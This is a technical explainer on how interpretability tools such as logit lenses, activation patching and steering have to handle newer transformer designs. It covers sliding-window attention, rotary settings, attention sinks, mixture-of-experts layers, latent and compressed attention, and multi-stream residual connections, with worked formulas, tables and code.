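Baichuan2's chat models rescale each row of the output matrix to the same length when they run. Unlike a constant factor or a cap, this step can change how the tokens rank, because the stored rows differ in length. If a logit lens multiplies by the stored weights instead of calling `lm_head`, it will favour tokens with long rows, and direct logit attribution will exaggerate their logits in the same way. TransformerLens rescales the rows once, after loading the model.

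## Sliding-window attention

The attention mask, which determines which tokens a position can read, is another part of the computation that usually has no module of its own. In GPT-2 and Llama every layer has the same mask, so a tool can mostly ignore it. Many newer models, such as gpt-oss, mix full-attention (global) layers with sliding-window (local) layers.

Models use local layers mainly to save memory. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text, but a local layer needs only those of the most recent tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, for a 2-billion-parameter model with 32,000 tokens of context, the cache added 60% to memory use when every layer was global, but less than 15% with three local layers for each global one and a window of 1,024 tokens. Changing the ratio of local to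 global layers had little effect on how well the model predicted text.

### The mask and its reach

If $W$ is the size of the window, position $i$ can read position $j$ when $i - W < j \le i$. That makes $W$ positions, including $i$ itself. The model adds a matrix $B$ to the attention scores before the softmax, which *You Only Cache Once* (2024) writes as

$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i - W < j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

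In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to itself and the positions just before it, up to the window size. With a window of 3, for example, position 4 attends to positions 2, 3 and 4. Positions outside the window get a score of minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The masking code in Hugging Face's Transformers library (2025) defines the window the same way.

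Information can travel further than the window by relay. In the second local layer, position $t$ can read position $t - (W-1)$, which has already read a further $W-1$ positions back in the first layer. Each additional layer extends the reach by the same amount, so after $L$ local layers the furthest position that can affect $t$ is

$$t - L(W-1)$$

or the start of the text if that comes first. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, proves this formula and shows that a single global layer extends the reach to the whole of the preceding text. Yang also considers layers that divide the text into fixed blocks, like the chunked attention that Transformers supports. If every layer uses the same blocks, information never crosses a boundary, however many layers there are.

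The formula gives an upper limit, and a model may make little use of distant relays. Yang trained small 20-layer models with a window of 128 and tested whether they could retrieve a token from earlier in the text, given four options. Accuracy was 54% when every layer was local and 77% when every fourth layer was global. Some of that gap may come from tokens that were out of reach, since 20 local layers cover only 2,540 positions and the models trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

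*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly looser formula, $L \times W$, which gives about 131,000 tokens for the model's 32 layers. This differs from the exact formula by only 32 positions, but an off-by-one error in the window itself can make two implementations disagree. The Transformers library had this problem with Flash Attention until version 4.56, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.56.0*. The error affected prompts longer than the window, so activations recorded with an older version may not match a new run.

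### Layer patterns in recent models

Window sizes vary widely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a window of 128 tokens, while *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) both give 4,096. Two models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*) and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, fall in between. The last column applies the reach formula to each run of consecutive local layers.

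| Model | Window | Pattern | Reach of one local run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | All 32 layers local | 131,040 |
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | Local and global alternate | 4,095 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 512 | Five local, one global | 2,555 |
| Gemma 3, larger sizes | 1,024 | Five local, one global | 5,115 |
| gpt-oss | 128 | Local and global alternate | 127 |
| OLMo 3 | 4,096 | Three local, one global | 12,285 |
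| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | Five local, one global | 5,115 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | Three local, one global | 6,141 |

Published descriptions of these settings are sometimes incomplete or wrong. The Gemma 3 report gives 1,024 tokens as the local window without mentioning that the 1B model has a smaller one. *SWAA* (2025), a paper on adding windows to existing models, lists layers 5, 11 and 17 of Gemma 3 as local layers, but they are global. The documentation for Google's Gemma library, which lists the type of every layer, agrees with the Gemma 3 report. A tool should read the settings from the configuration of the exact model it loads.

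### A worked example with Gemma 3 1B

A copy of Gemma 3 1B's configuration on Hugging Face lists 26 layers, a `sliding_window` of 512 and a `sliding_window_pattern` of 6, which means every sixth layer is global. Counting from zero, the global layers are 5, 11, 17 and 23. The other 22 are local, including the last two, 24 and 25.

Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens, at positions 0 to 3,999, and a researcher replaces the embedding at position 1,000 with one from another run. The table shows the earliest position that can affect the residual stream at the last token:

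| After layer | Type | Earliest position that can matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local | 3,488 |
| 1 | Local | 2,977 |
| 2 | Local | 2,466 |
| 3 | Local | 1,955 |
| 4 | Local | 1,444 |
| 5 | Global | 0 |

Together, the first five layers reach back $5 \times 511 = 2{,}555$ positions from the last token, which is not far enough to include position 1,000. The patch therefore has no effect on their computations at the last token, whatever the new embedding contains. Layer 5 is the first layer where the patch can affect the last token.

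A plot of the patch's effect at the last token would stay at zero for five layers and then might jump at layer 5. The timing of the jump is weak evidence that layer 5 contains heads specialised for retrieving this information, because no earlier layer could have retrieved it. The researcher could move the patched token to within 500 positions of the end and repeat the experiment. If the effect then appears in an earlier layer, the delay came from the window.

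Patches further up the model have limits too. After layer 5, the residual stream at every position may contain information from the whole preceding text, but a new change has to travel again from where the researcher makes it. If the patch replaces the input to layer 6 at position 1,000, the local layers 6 to 10 can carry the change only 2,555 positions, and the last token can't respond until layer 11. In general, when every layer from $a$ to $b$ is local, a patch to the input of layer $a$ can affect the output of layer $b$ over a distance of at most

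$$(b - a + 1)(W - 1)$$

For the input to layer 24, this gives $2 \times 511 = 1{,}022$ positions. Patching any token further back can't change the prediction at the last token, even if its residual stream contains the answer. This limit doesn't apply to OLMo 3 and Gemma 4, because their last layer is always global.

These exact zeros also help with testing. If a patch outside the reach changes the result, the tool is probably using the wrong mask.

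### Giving each layer the right type and mask

Recent versions of Transformers store the type of each layer in a list called `layer_types`, so a tool can work out all the windows in a few lines:

```python
config = model.config.get_text_config()
windows = [
    config.sliding_window if kind == "sliding_attention" else None
    for kind in config.layer_types
]
```

For Gemma 3 1B, this returns 512 for 22 layers and `None` for the four global layers. Some older configuration files contain only `sliding_window_pattern`, so the library or the tool has to build the list from it.

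The window size a program loads can differ from the one in the model's configuration file. *convert : force setting sliding_window from original config* describes a fix for this in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The fix applies to EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into vectors for search. The Gemma 3 configuration class adjusts the window size when it loads, so llama.cpp now reads the number from the original file. The same window size $W$ can also cover a different number of positions depending on the model. For models that attend in both directions, the masking code in Transformers allows a distance of up to $W$ on either side, so each token can attend to $2W + 1$ positions instead of $W$.

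A window setting also has no effect if the model's code never uses it. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment that added windows to Qwen3.5 in vLLM. The engine supports a separate window for each layer, but the attention code for Qwen3.5 never passed one on. No configuration option could change that, so the researchers had to write a wrapper.

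Tools that run the original model code get the correct mask without extra work. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo3 module* describes OLMo 3 as identical to OLMo 2 in weights and components. The only difference is the window on some layers, and the Hugging Face code builds the mask for those layers itself. The OLMo 3 adapter therefore reuses the OLMo 2 mapping unchanged. A reimplementation would have to build both masks and assign the right one to each layer.

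The drawback of an unchanged mapping is that the standard names don't indicate a layer's type. In Gemma 3, `blocks.4.attn` is local and `blocks.5.attn` is global, but a researcher who sees only the names has no reason to treat the two layers differently.

Wrapping also doesn't help a tool that recomputes attention from saved queries and keys, as IBM's vLLM plug-in does. With an ordinary causal mask, the tool would give weight to tokens outside the window. For example, if a head in Gemma 3 1B gives every token the same score, then at the end of a 4,000-token prompt, each of the 512 tokens in the window should get a weight of 1/512. The causal mask would give each of them 1/4,000 and assign 87% of the attention to tokens outside the window.

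A tool can't always copy the mask from the model, because the Transformers library doesn't always build one. When the library uses PyTorch's built-in attention function and the prompt is shorter than the window, it can skip the mask and pass `None`. A tool that needs the window size should read it from the configuration.

### Separate rotary settings and head widths

Local and global layers may also encode position differently. Rotary position encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair $k$ at position $i$, the angle is

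$$\phi_{i,k} = i \, b^{-2k/d_{\text{head}}}$$

where $b$ is a constant called the base. The model rotates queries and keys in the same way, so their score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A larger base makes the rotation slower, which suits layers that compare tokens far apart.

Gemma 3 uses a RoPE base of 10,000 in local layers and 1,000,000 in global ones. The 1B model has a head width of 256, so a pair halfway through the head ($k = 64$) rotates by 0.01 radians per position in a local layer and 0.001 in a global one. Over 300 positions, the pair rotates by 3 radians in a local layer, almost half a turn, but only 0.3 in a global one. If a tool used the local base in a global layer, it would nearly reverse this pair's contribution to the score between two tokens that far apart. Checking that the attention matrix has the right shape and that its rows sum to one would not reveal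 the error.

Configuration files store these settings in at least two ways. The older Gemma 3 format has `rope_theta` for global layers and `rope_local_base_freq` for local ones. A tool written for Llama would probably read only `rope_theta` and apply the global base to all 26 layers, which is wrong for 22 of them. A newer file on Hugging Face has a single `rope_parameters` entry with separate values for each layer type. Muse Glimmer needs different handling because only its local layers use rotary encoding. Its global layers get position information indirectly, from the local layers around them.

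Gemma 3 has two sets of rotary settings, but TransformerLens's component tests, which check parts of the model separately, use the same set for every attention wrapper. The developers chose the local settings because 85% of the layers use them, so the tests run layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 with the wrong rotation. The developers document this gap as an acceptable compromise.

These tests can still show that the wrapper and the original module agree when both receive the same rotation, but not that a global layer receives the right rotation in the complete model. The Hugging Face code should supply the right rotation in normal use, so the gap doesn't mean that researchers are getting wrong results. But anyone relying on Gemma 3's global heads should compare the outputs of the whole model, preferably on a prompt longer than the window.

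In Gemma 4, attention heads are 256 wide in local layers and 512 wide in global ones, according to the configuration on Hugging Face. A tool that used 256 everywhere would split each global query head in two and report twice as many heads as the layer has. Global layers also have unified keys and values, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, so a tool that expects a separate value projection in every layer may not find one there.

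### Caches that discard old keys

Once a token has left a local layer's window, no later token can read its key or value there, so the model can delete both. Mistral 7B's cache has $W$ slots and stores position $i$ in slot $i \bmod W$. With a window of 4,096, position 5,000 goes into slot 904 and overwrites position 904. Jiang and colleagues report that this makes the cache eight times smaller for a 32,000-token text. The Transformers library has also discarded unneeded keys and values for local layers since version 4.56.

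A tool that reads the cache after generation will therefore find the complete text in global layers and only the most recent part in local ones. It also can't use the index in the cache as the token's position. If a local layer keeps its latest $n$ keys in order and the newest is at position $t$, the key at index $c$ belongs to position

$$t - n + 1 + c$$

A cache like Mistral 7B's may not store its entries in token order. The same problem affects attention weights recorded during generation, because each column corresponds to a key in the cache. A script that labels the first column "first token" would be right for global layers but wrong for local layers once the text is longer than the window.

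The simplest solution is to generate the text first, then run all of it through the model once with `use_cache=False`. The recorded attention matrices then have a row and a column for every token, and the mask makes the entries outside the window zero. This uses more memory, since eager attention stores the whole matrix even if most of its entries are zero.

### Learned attention sinks

Attention weights in gpt-oss need extra care in both types of layer. Each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which OpenAI explains allows the head to pay no attention to any token. With $s_{ij}$ for the score between positions $i$ and $j$, and $b_h$ for the bias of head $h$, the weight is

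$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $k$ runs over the visible positions. The bias acts like the score of an additional token that has a value vector of zero. It takes some of the attention but adds nothing to the head's output, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one.

If three visible tokens have scores of 0 and the bias satisfies $e^{b_h} = 3$, each token gets a weight of 1/6, and the weights sum to 0.5. A tool that left out the bias when recomputing attention would give each token a weight of 1/3, making the head's output twice as large as in the model. A test that requires every row to sum to one would pass despite this error, and would fail if the tool computed the weights correctly.

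Attention plots can cause a similar mistake if they rescale each row to sum to one. A head with 98% of its attention on the bias would look as active as any other. Showing the missing weight, $1 - \sum_j A_{ij}$, as a separate column is more informative.

Many models without a learned bias have a different kind of attention sink, in which a head with nothing useful to attend to puts most of its weight on an ordinary token, often the first one. In a local layer, this token eventually leaves the window. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies what happens then in three Gemma 4 models, using 100 images, each followed by a question. At the standard setting, an image takes up about 1,080 tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text before the image in local layers. In those layers, the image received 51% to 60% of the question's attention.

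They then reduced each image to 261 tokens, which brought the whole prompt inside the window. The absolute attention on the strongest image token fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, and attention spread over the text before the image. The researchers conclude that the image tokens had been receiving attention that would otherwise have gone to the text. Reducing the image also removes visual detail, which could itself have changed the attention. However, the strongest token's share of the attention within the image hardly changed in two of the three models (from 37% to 35% in one and from 17% to 19% in the other), which fits their explanation. High attention on an image token in a local layer is therefore not good evidence that the corresponding part of the image is important to the model.

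### Comparing local and global heads

If a prompt has no more than $W$ tokens, a local layer's mask is identical to a global layer's. Many interpretability experiments use prompts of 10 to 50 tokens, which fit inside every window in the table, so they don't show how the model behaves once the window starts to exclude tokens. Testing that requires a prompt of more than 4,096 tokens for OLMo 3 but only more than 128 for gpt-oss, a length that a chat prompt with a few instructions can reach. Even on short prompts, local and global heads may behave differently because of their training and rotary settings.

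On longer prompts, differences between heads can come from the attention mask. One simple measure of a head is the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. At the end of a 4,000-token prompt, a head in Gemma 3 1B that spread its attention evenly would have an average distance of about 2,000 tokens in a global layer and 256 in a local one. Sorting the model's heads by this measure would mostly separate global layers from local ones.

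The standard test for induction heads can miss heads that use sliding-window attention. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers usually find them by repeating a random sequence and measuring the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first. With a sequence of 200 tokens, that token is 199 positions back. Local heads in gpt-oss can reach only 127 positions back, so the 1,152 local heads in gpt-oss-120b, which make up half of its layers, would score zero. With a sequence of 100 tokens, the same heads could pass the test. It is best to report results for local and global heads separately and to choose distances that both types can reach.

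Researchers can also test how much a model relies on distant text by switching its layers between local and global attention. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) does this with models that have only global layers. The method makes every layer local, then switches one layer at a time back to global and measures the change in prediction error. For a 36-layer model, this takes 37 runs for each of 64 prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes on four GPUs. The most useful layers were spread across early, middle and late depths. Because the method tests each layer alone, it could miss layers that help only in combination. The model was also never trained with local layers, so some of the error may come from the unfamiliar setup rather than the loss of distant text.

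How important a global layer appears also depends on the measure used. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) tested replacing each global layer of gpt-oss-120b with a local one that had a window of 8,192 tokens. The paper's standard score, which compares the model's final hidden states before and after the replacement, has a "locality bias" because nearby text is enough to predict most tokens. An average over all tokens can make a global layer look unimportant even if the model needs it to answer a question about something 20,000 tokens earlier. Researchers studying long-range behaviour should measure the effect on tokens whose prediction depends on distant text.

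## Mixtures of experts, compressed attention and several residual streams

A model with sliding windows still has every hook point that tools use, and each one returns a familiar kind of tensor, but this isn't true of other recent designs. In a mixture of experts, the MLP a researcher wants to hook may be only a slice of a larger tensor. Compressed attention produces several tensors that could each count as the key, and some models have four residual streams for every token.

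### How a router picks experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains a router and many small MLPs, the experts. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. In the most common form,

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{e \in T(x)} w_e \, E_e(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts with the largest $p_e$, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $w_e$ is its weight. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, runs 8 of 64 experts for each token and uses $w_e = p_e$. Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE runs 8 of 128 and rescales the eight weights to sum to one.

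DeepSeek's models depart from this form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a model that replaces the softmax with the square root of a softplus function and adds shared experts, which process every token. To spread the load across experts, the router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top $k$, but leaves the bias out of the weights on their outputs. A tool that recomputes the router's choice from the scores alone can therefore pick the wrong experts.

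In the first few blocks of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function of the token's ID picks the experts, so a given token goes to the same ones in every context. Patching the residual stream there can't change which experts are picked. A finding that one of these experts "specialises" in certain words would only describe which tokens the hash function assigns to it.

### Recovering one expert from a fused tensor

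PyTorch attaches hooks to modules, but current versions of the Transformers library don't give each expert its own module. TransformerLens describes the layout in OLMoE, and Qwen3-MoE uses the same one. The tensor `gate_up_proj`, with shape (experts, 2 × d_mlp, d_model), holds the gate and up matrices of all the experts, and `down_proj`, with shape (experts, d_model, d_mlp), holds their down matrices. Each expert is a slice of both tensors, so it has no module path or call of its own.

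The names in the weight files can differ from those in the loaded model. According to *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a guide from the training framework VeOmni, Qwen3-MoE's files still list separate entries such as `experts.0.gate_proj.weight`, which the loader merges.

A tool can still recompute an expert's activations from the layer's input and the router's choice. VeOmni gives both of the router's outputs the shape (tokens, top_k), one for the indices of the selected experts and one for their weights. With the batch and position dimensions of the input flattened into one, the calculation for expert `e` is:

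```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def run_expert(experts, x, selected, weights, e):
    token, slot = (selected == e).nonzero(as_tuple=True)
    gate, up = (x[token] @ experts.gate_up_proj[e].T).chunk(2, dim=-1)
    hidden = F.silu(gate) * up
    output = hidden @ experts.down_proj[e].T
    return token, hidden, output * weights[token, slot, None]
```

The first line finds the tokens that the router sent to this expert. The function returns their indices, the expert's hidden activations and its weighted contribution to the residual stream. Adding up the contributions of all 64 OLMoE experts at each token should reproduce the layer's output to within rounding error.

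That test is worth running because omitting the transpose, a common mistake, causes no error on OLMoE. The model's d_mlp is 1,024 and its d_model is 2,048, so each expert's slice of `gate_up_proj` is a square matrix. Orientation varies between models. VeOmni reports that the files for the image-and-text version of Qwen3-MoE store both tensors with their last two dimensions swapped. gpt-oss alternates gate and up entries instead of putting them in two halves, so `chunk` would mix them.

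The recomputed activations are copies, so changing them doesn't affect the model. But because the layer's output is a sum, the tool can intervene by computing the expert's contribution with and without the change and adding the difference to the layer's output in an ordinary forward hook.

### Averages and ablations when most experts are idle

If the router spreads tokens evenly, an OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight and a Qwen3-MoE expert on one in sixteen. Researchers can average a Qwen3-MoE expert's output over the tokens it processed, or over all tokens with zeros for the rest. The second average would be sixteen times smaller, so they should report which one they used, along with the number of tokens. A 1,000-token prompt gives each Qwen3-MoE expert about 62 examples on average, and a rarely chosen expert may have none.

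Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average. For an expert, it should average over the tokens the expert processed and replace the expert's output only on those tokens. Applying this average to every token would add the expert's typical output to tokens the router had sent elsewhere.

Removing an expert can also mean different things. Suppose a router picks two of four experts, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, then rescales the chosen pair:

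| Intervention | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Set A's output to zero | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Remove A after the choice and rescale | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Block A before the choice | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Setting expert A's output to zero measures what A contributed to this prediction. Blocking A before the experts are chosen measures how well the model performs without it, because C replaces it. If C does a similar job, A could matter a great deal by the first test and hardly at all by the second.

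Activation patching is harder when the two runs send a token to different experts, because an expert may have an activation in one run and none in the other. Patching the residual stream before the layer avoids this, but the new vector may change both which experts the router chooses and what each expert computes. Repeating the patch with the router's original choice held fixed separates the two effects.

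TransformerLens wraps mixture-of-experts layers in a component called `MoEBridge`. The library's Qwen3-MoE adapter supports only models in which every block has experts. Alibaba's configuration format also allows some blocks to have an ordinary MLP, but the adapter can't wrap those models because `MoEBridge` doesn't handle the ordinary path. This limit doesn't apply to the whole library, since the adapter for DeepSeek-V3, whose first few blocks have ordinary MLPs, supports both kinds of block.

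### Multi-head latent attention step by step

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in its V2 model to shrink the KV cache. As *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) summarises it, the model projects keys and values into a shared low-rank latent, a short vector from which it can rebuild both. The table follows one token through a layer of DeepSeek-V3, which has a width of 7,168 and 128 heads:

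| Step | Module | Result for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the query | `q_a_proj` | 1,536 |
| Expand it for each head | `q_b_proj` | 128 heads × (128 content + 64 rotary) |
| Compress keys and values | `kv_a_proj_with_mqa` | 512 latent + 64 rotary |
| Expand the latent for each head | `kv_b_proj` | 128 heads × (128 key + 128 value) |
| Rotate the rotary parts and join them to the content parts | none | Queries and keys of 128 heads × 192 |
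| Combine the heads' outputs | `o_proj` | 7,168 |

The model normalises the compressed query and the latent before it expands them. It keeps the rotary part of the key separate because rotation depends on position, and the latent has to stay free of position. All heads share one rotary key. With $c_j$ for the normalised latent at position $j$ and $W_K^h$ for the matrix that expands it into the key of head $h$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

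$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{q_{i,h}^{C} \cdot W_K^h c_j + q_{i,h}^{R} \cdot k_j^{R}}{\sqrt{192}}$$

where $C$ marks the content part and $R$ the rotary part. (DeepSeek-V3 also rescales the scores for long contexts.) The cache needs only $c_j$ and $k_j^R$, which together have 576 numbers per token. The full keys and values would take $128 \times (192 + 128) = 40{,}960$.

If a tool computes the head width by dividing the model's width by the number of heads, it gets 56, which doesn't match any of the widths in this layer. Keys and values also have different widths, so code that reshapes both the same way will fail on one of them.

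A hook named "key" could plausibly return any of four tensors:

| Tensor | Shape | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | (batch, position, 512) | Keys and values of every head |
| Rotary key | (batch, position, 64) | One part of the scores in every head |
| Content key | (batch, position, 128, 128) | One part of a single head's scores |
| Full key | (batch, position, 128, 192) | A single head's scores |

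The full key is the best vector to call the "key", because the model compares it with the query and researchers can reuse code from other models. The latent should have its own name, because patching it also changes what the heads copy. A researcher who patches it as the "key" therefore can't tell whether the effect came from where the heads attended. When averaging keys across positions, researchers should take the rotary part from before the rotation.

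Some inference engines never compute the full key. The first product in the score formula also equals $(W_K^{h\top} q_{i,h}^C) \cdot c_j$, so an engine can multiply the query by $W_K^{h\top}$ and take the dot product of the result with the cached latent. This gives the same scores with far less memory traffic, but a tool running on such an engine has to rebuild the keys from the latent and can't edit a single head's key in place.

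### Keys that cover many tokens

DeepSeek-V4 also compresses its attention cache across tokens. In its Compressed Sparse Attention, every few tokens are merged into one cache entry, and each query reads only the entries that a small scoring network, the indexer, ranks highest. Its Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry, but each query reads all the entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash select up to 512 entries, and another 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1.

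In those 20 layers, a 128,000-token prompt leaves about 1,000 compressed entries. Each key, and so each column of the attention matrix, then stands for a stretch of text instead of a single token. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that an entry's validity depends on the whole prefix from which the model built it. A tool therefore shouldn't copy an entry into a run with different text and treat it as a token's key. Patching a token's residual stream before the layer compresses it still has a clear meaning.

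Compressed Sparse Attention also attends to a small window of recent, uncompressed tokens, so a recorded attention row mixes columns for compressed blocks with columns for single tokens. A zero for a distant block may mean that the indexer never selected it. Each column in an attention plot for these layers needs a label showing the range of tokens it covers.

### Hyper-connections turn the stream into a matrix

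Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed replacing the single residual stream with several parallel ones and learned connections between them. The model copies the token embedding $n$ times, which gives a matrix $X_0$ with $n$ rows, one for each stream. Every sublayer (an attention layer or an MLP, with its normalisation) then updates the matrix:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l \, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

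The read weights $A_l$ combine the streams into a single vector of the normal width. The sublayer $F_l$ processes it, and the write weights $C_l$ set how much of the result each stream receives. Meanwhile, the $n \times n$ mixing matrix $B_l$ exchanges content between the streams. After the last block, the model adds the streams together and applies the final normalisation and output matrix. In the version that Zhu and colleagues recommend, the weights depend partly on the token. In their tests, a version of OLMoE with four streams converged 1.8 times faster than the original.

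Repeated mixing can make training unstable. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the combined mixing matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps every entry of $B_l$ non-negative and makes each row and column sum to one, so mixing only redistributes what is already in the streams. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time.

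DeepSeek adopted mHC for V4, and other developers have since released models with several streams:

| Model (2026) | Residual state |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mHC, 4 streams × 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mHC, 4 streams × 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | mHC, 4 streams |
| Tencent's Hy4-preview | "Identity" hyper-connections, 4 streams |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated residual with 4 branches |

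The sizes come from Raschka, and the V4.1 entry comes from LMSYS (2026), a group that works on fast model serving. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) names the last two models.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the residual stream that a tool reads has shape (batch, position, 4, 4096) instead of (batch, position, 4096), so caching it takes four times as much memory. The inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP keep their usual width, so hooks there work as before. But a sublayer's output is no longer what the model adds to the stream, because the model first applies the write weights to it.

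### What the logit lens has to add up

Normalising the four-stream tensor and multiplying it by the output matrix raises no error. It just returns four predictions per token, one from each stream. To get the model's own kind of prediction, the lens has to merge the streams as the model does at the end. For the original design, this gives

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \, \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{n} X_{l+1}^{(s)}\right)$$

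where $X^{(s)}$ is stream $s$. A later model may weight the streams before adding them, so the developer should take the merge from the model's code. Applying it to the output of the last block and comparing the result with the input to the final normalisation will confirm the choice.

The mHC constraint makes this lens easier to justify. Since each column of $B_l$ sums to one, mixing leaves the total of the streams unchanged. Writing $S_l$ for that total, $y_l$ for the output of the sublayer and $C_l^{(s)}$ for the write weight of stream $s$,

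$$S_{l+1} = S_l + \left(\sum_{s} C_l^{(s)}\right) y_l$$

The total therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream. Direct logit attribution still works if the tool multiplies each sublayer's output by its total write weight. In DeepSeek-V4, each of a sublayer's four write weights lies between 0 and 2, so omitting this factor could badly distort the ranking of the layers. The tool also has to multiply the embedding by four, since the model starts with four copies of it.

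In the original hyper-connections, or if the final merge weights the streams differently, the total isn't enough. The contribution of sublayer $l$ to the final matrix is then

$$B_{L-1} \cdots B_{l+1} \, C_l \, y_l$$

where $L$ is the number of sublayers, so the tool has to save every mixing matrix for every token.

### Steering and patching four streams

Steering code written for a single stream also runs unchanged on four. PyTorch broadcasts a vector of length 4,096 across the larger tensor, adding it to every stream. Each row of $B_l$ sums to one, so mixing doesn't change a vector that is present equally in all four streams, and it persists through the model much as it would in a single stream. Sublayers read it at different strengths, though, because their read weights needn't sum to one. If the model adds the streams at the end, the total contains the vector four times.

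Measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest that adding the vector to only one stream could easily fail. Zhao and colleagues recorded the read, write and mixing weights on 512 sequences of web text. A typical sublayer read mainly from about two of the four streams, and the main streams changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 did in 36 of the 42 sublayers after that. The streams mixed very little in the later layers, so a vector added to stream 0 at layer 25 would mostly stay there, and few later sublayers would read it strongly.

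The streams also hold different content. They start identical, but from layer 1 onward their average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 1 means the same direction. A steering vector computed from the average of the four streams discards those differences. Computing a separate vector for each stream and adding it to that stream is more faithful. Because the streams differ, a classifier trained on one may not work on another.

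Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights while the model ran and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well:

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22 to 42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0 to 21 | 41.4% |
| Mixing in layers 0 to 21 fixed at its average over tokens | 0.2% |
| Each sublayer reads only its three strongest streams | 2.4% |
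| Each sublayer reads only its two strongest streams | 12.1% |

A tool that needs the mixing matrices could probably save memory by storing one average matrix for each early sublayer and treating the matrices of late sublayers as the identity. This approximation does little harm to the model on average, but it may not preserve the effect of a particular head. Perplexity can also understate damage to specific abilities. When each sublayer wrote only to its two strongest streams, perplexity rose by 14%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 96% to 58%.

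These results come from one checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single stream dominated in models of 120 and 360 million parameters, so researchers should measure the weights in each new model before choosing a stream to study. *Ablate and Rescue* presents what it calls the first open-source mHC language model and uses causal interventions to study how the streams carry information.

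In activation patching, copying all four streams at every position restores the clean prediction, as copying the residual stream does in a standard model. Copying one stream tests only that stream. LMSYS reports that in DeepSeek-V4.1, each sublayer uses mixing coefficients that the previous sublayer produced. A complete patch in that model would also have to copy those coefficients, because they pass between sublayers separately from the streams.

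Among the fast engines, interp-engine can read and write the separate streams, but Lin doesn't give the shape of the returned tensor. Before using its hook point, a researcher should check whether it returns all four streams or a merged vector.

### Layers that share keys and values

Some layers in the smaller Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer instead of computing their own, so they lack the `k_proj` and `v_proj` modules. The layers with unified keys and values lack only `v_proj`. *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, a proposed change to TransformerLens by huseyincavusbi that was still under review in late June 2026, marks these modules as optional and leaves the attention calculation to the Hugging Face code.

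Marking a module as optional prevents a crash, but the researcher still has to know what an intervention would do. When layers share keys, patching the keys in the layer that computes them changes every layer that reuses them. To change the keys for only one of the layers that reuse them, the tool has to intervene inside that layer's attention calculation. Where keys and values come from one projection, editing the output of `k_proj` changes both. The keys and values still aren't interchangeable, because Gemma 4 applies a separate normalisation to the values.

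Gemma 4's RMSNorm multiplies by the stored weight itself, not by one plus the weight as in earlier Gemma models, so a folding routine copied from the Gemma 3 adapter would use the wrong gains. E2B and E4B also have per-layer embeddings, which are extra token vectors for individual blocks. An attribution that counts only the first embedding, attention and the MLPs will leave out these per-layer embeddings.

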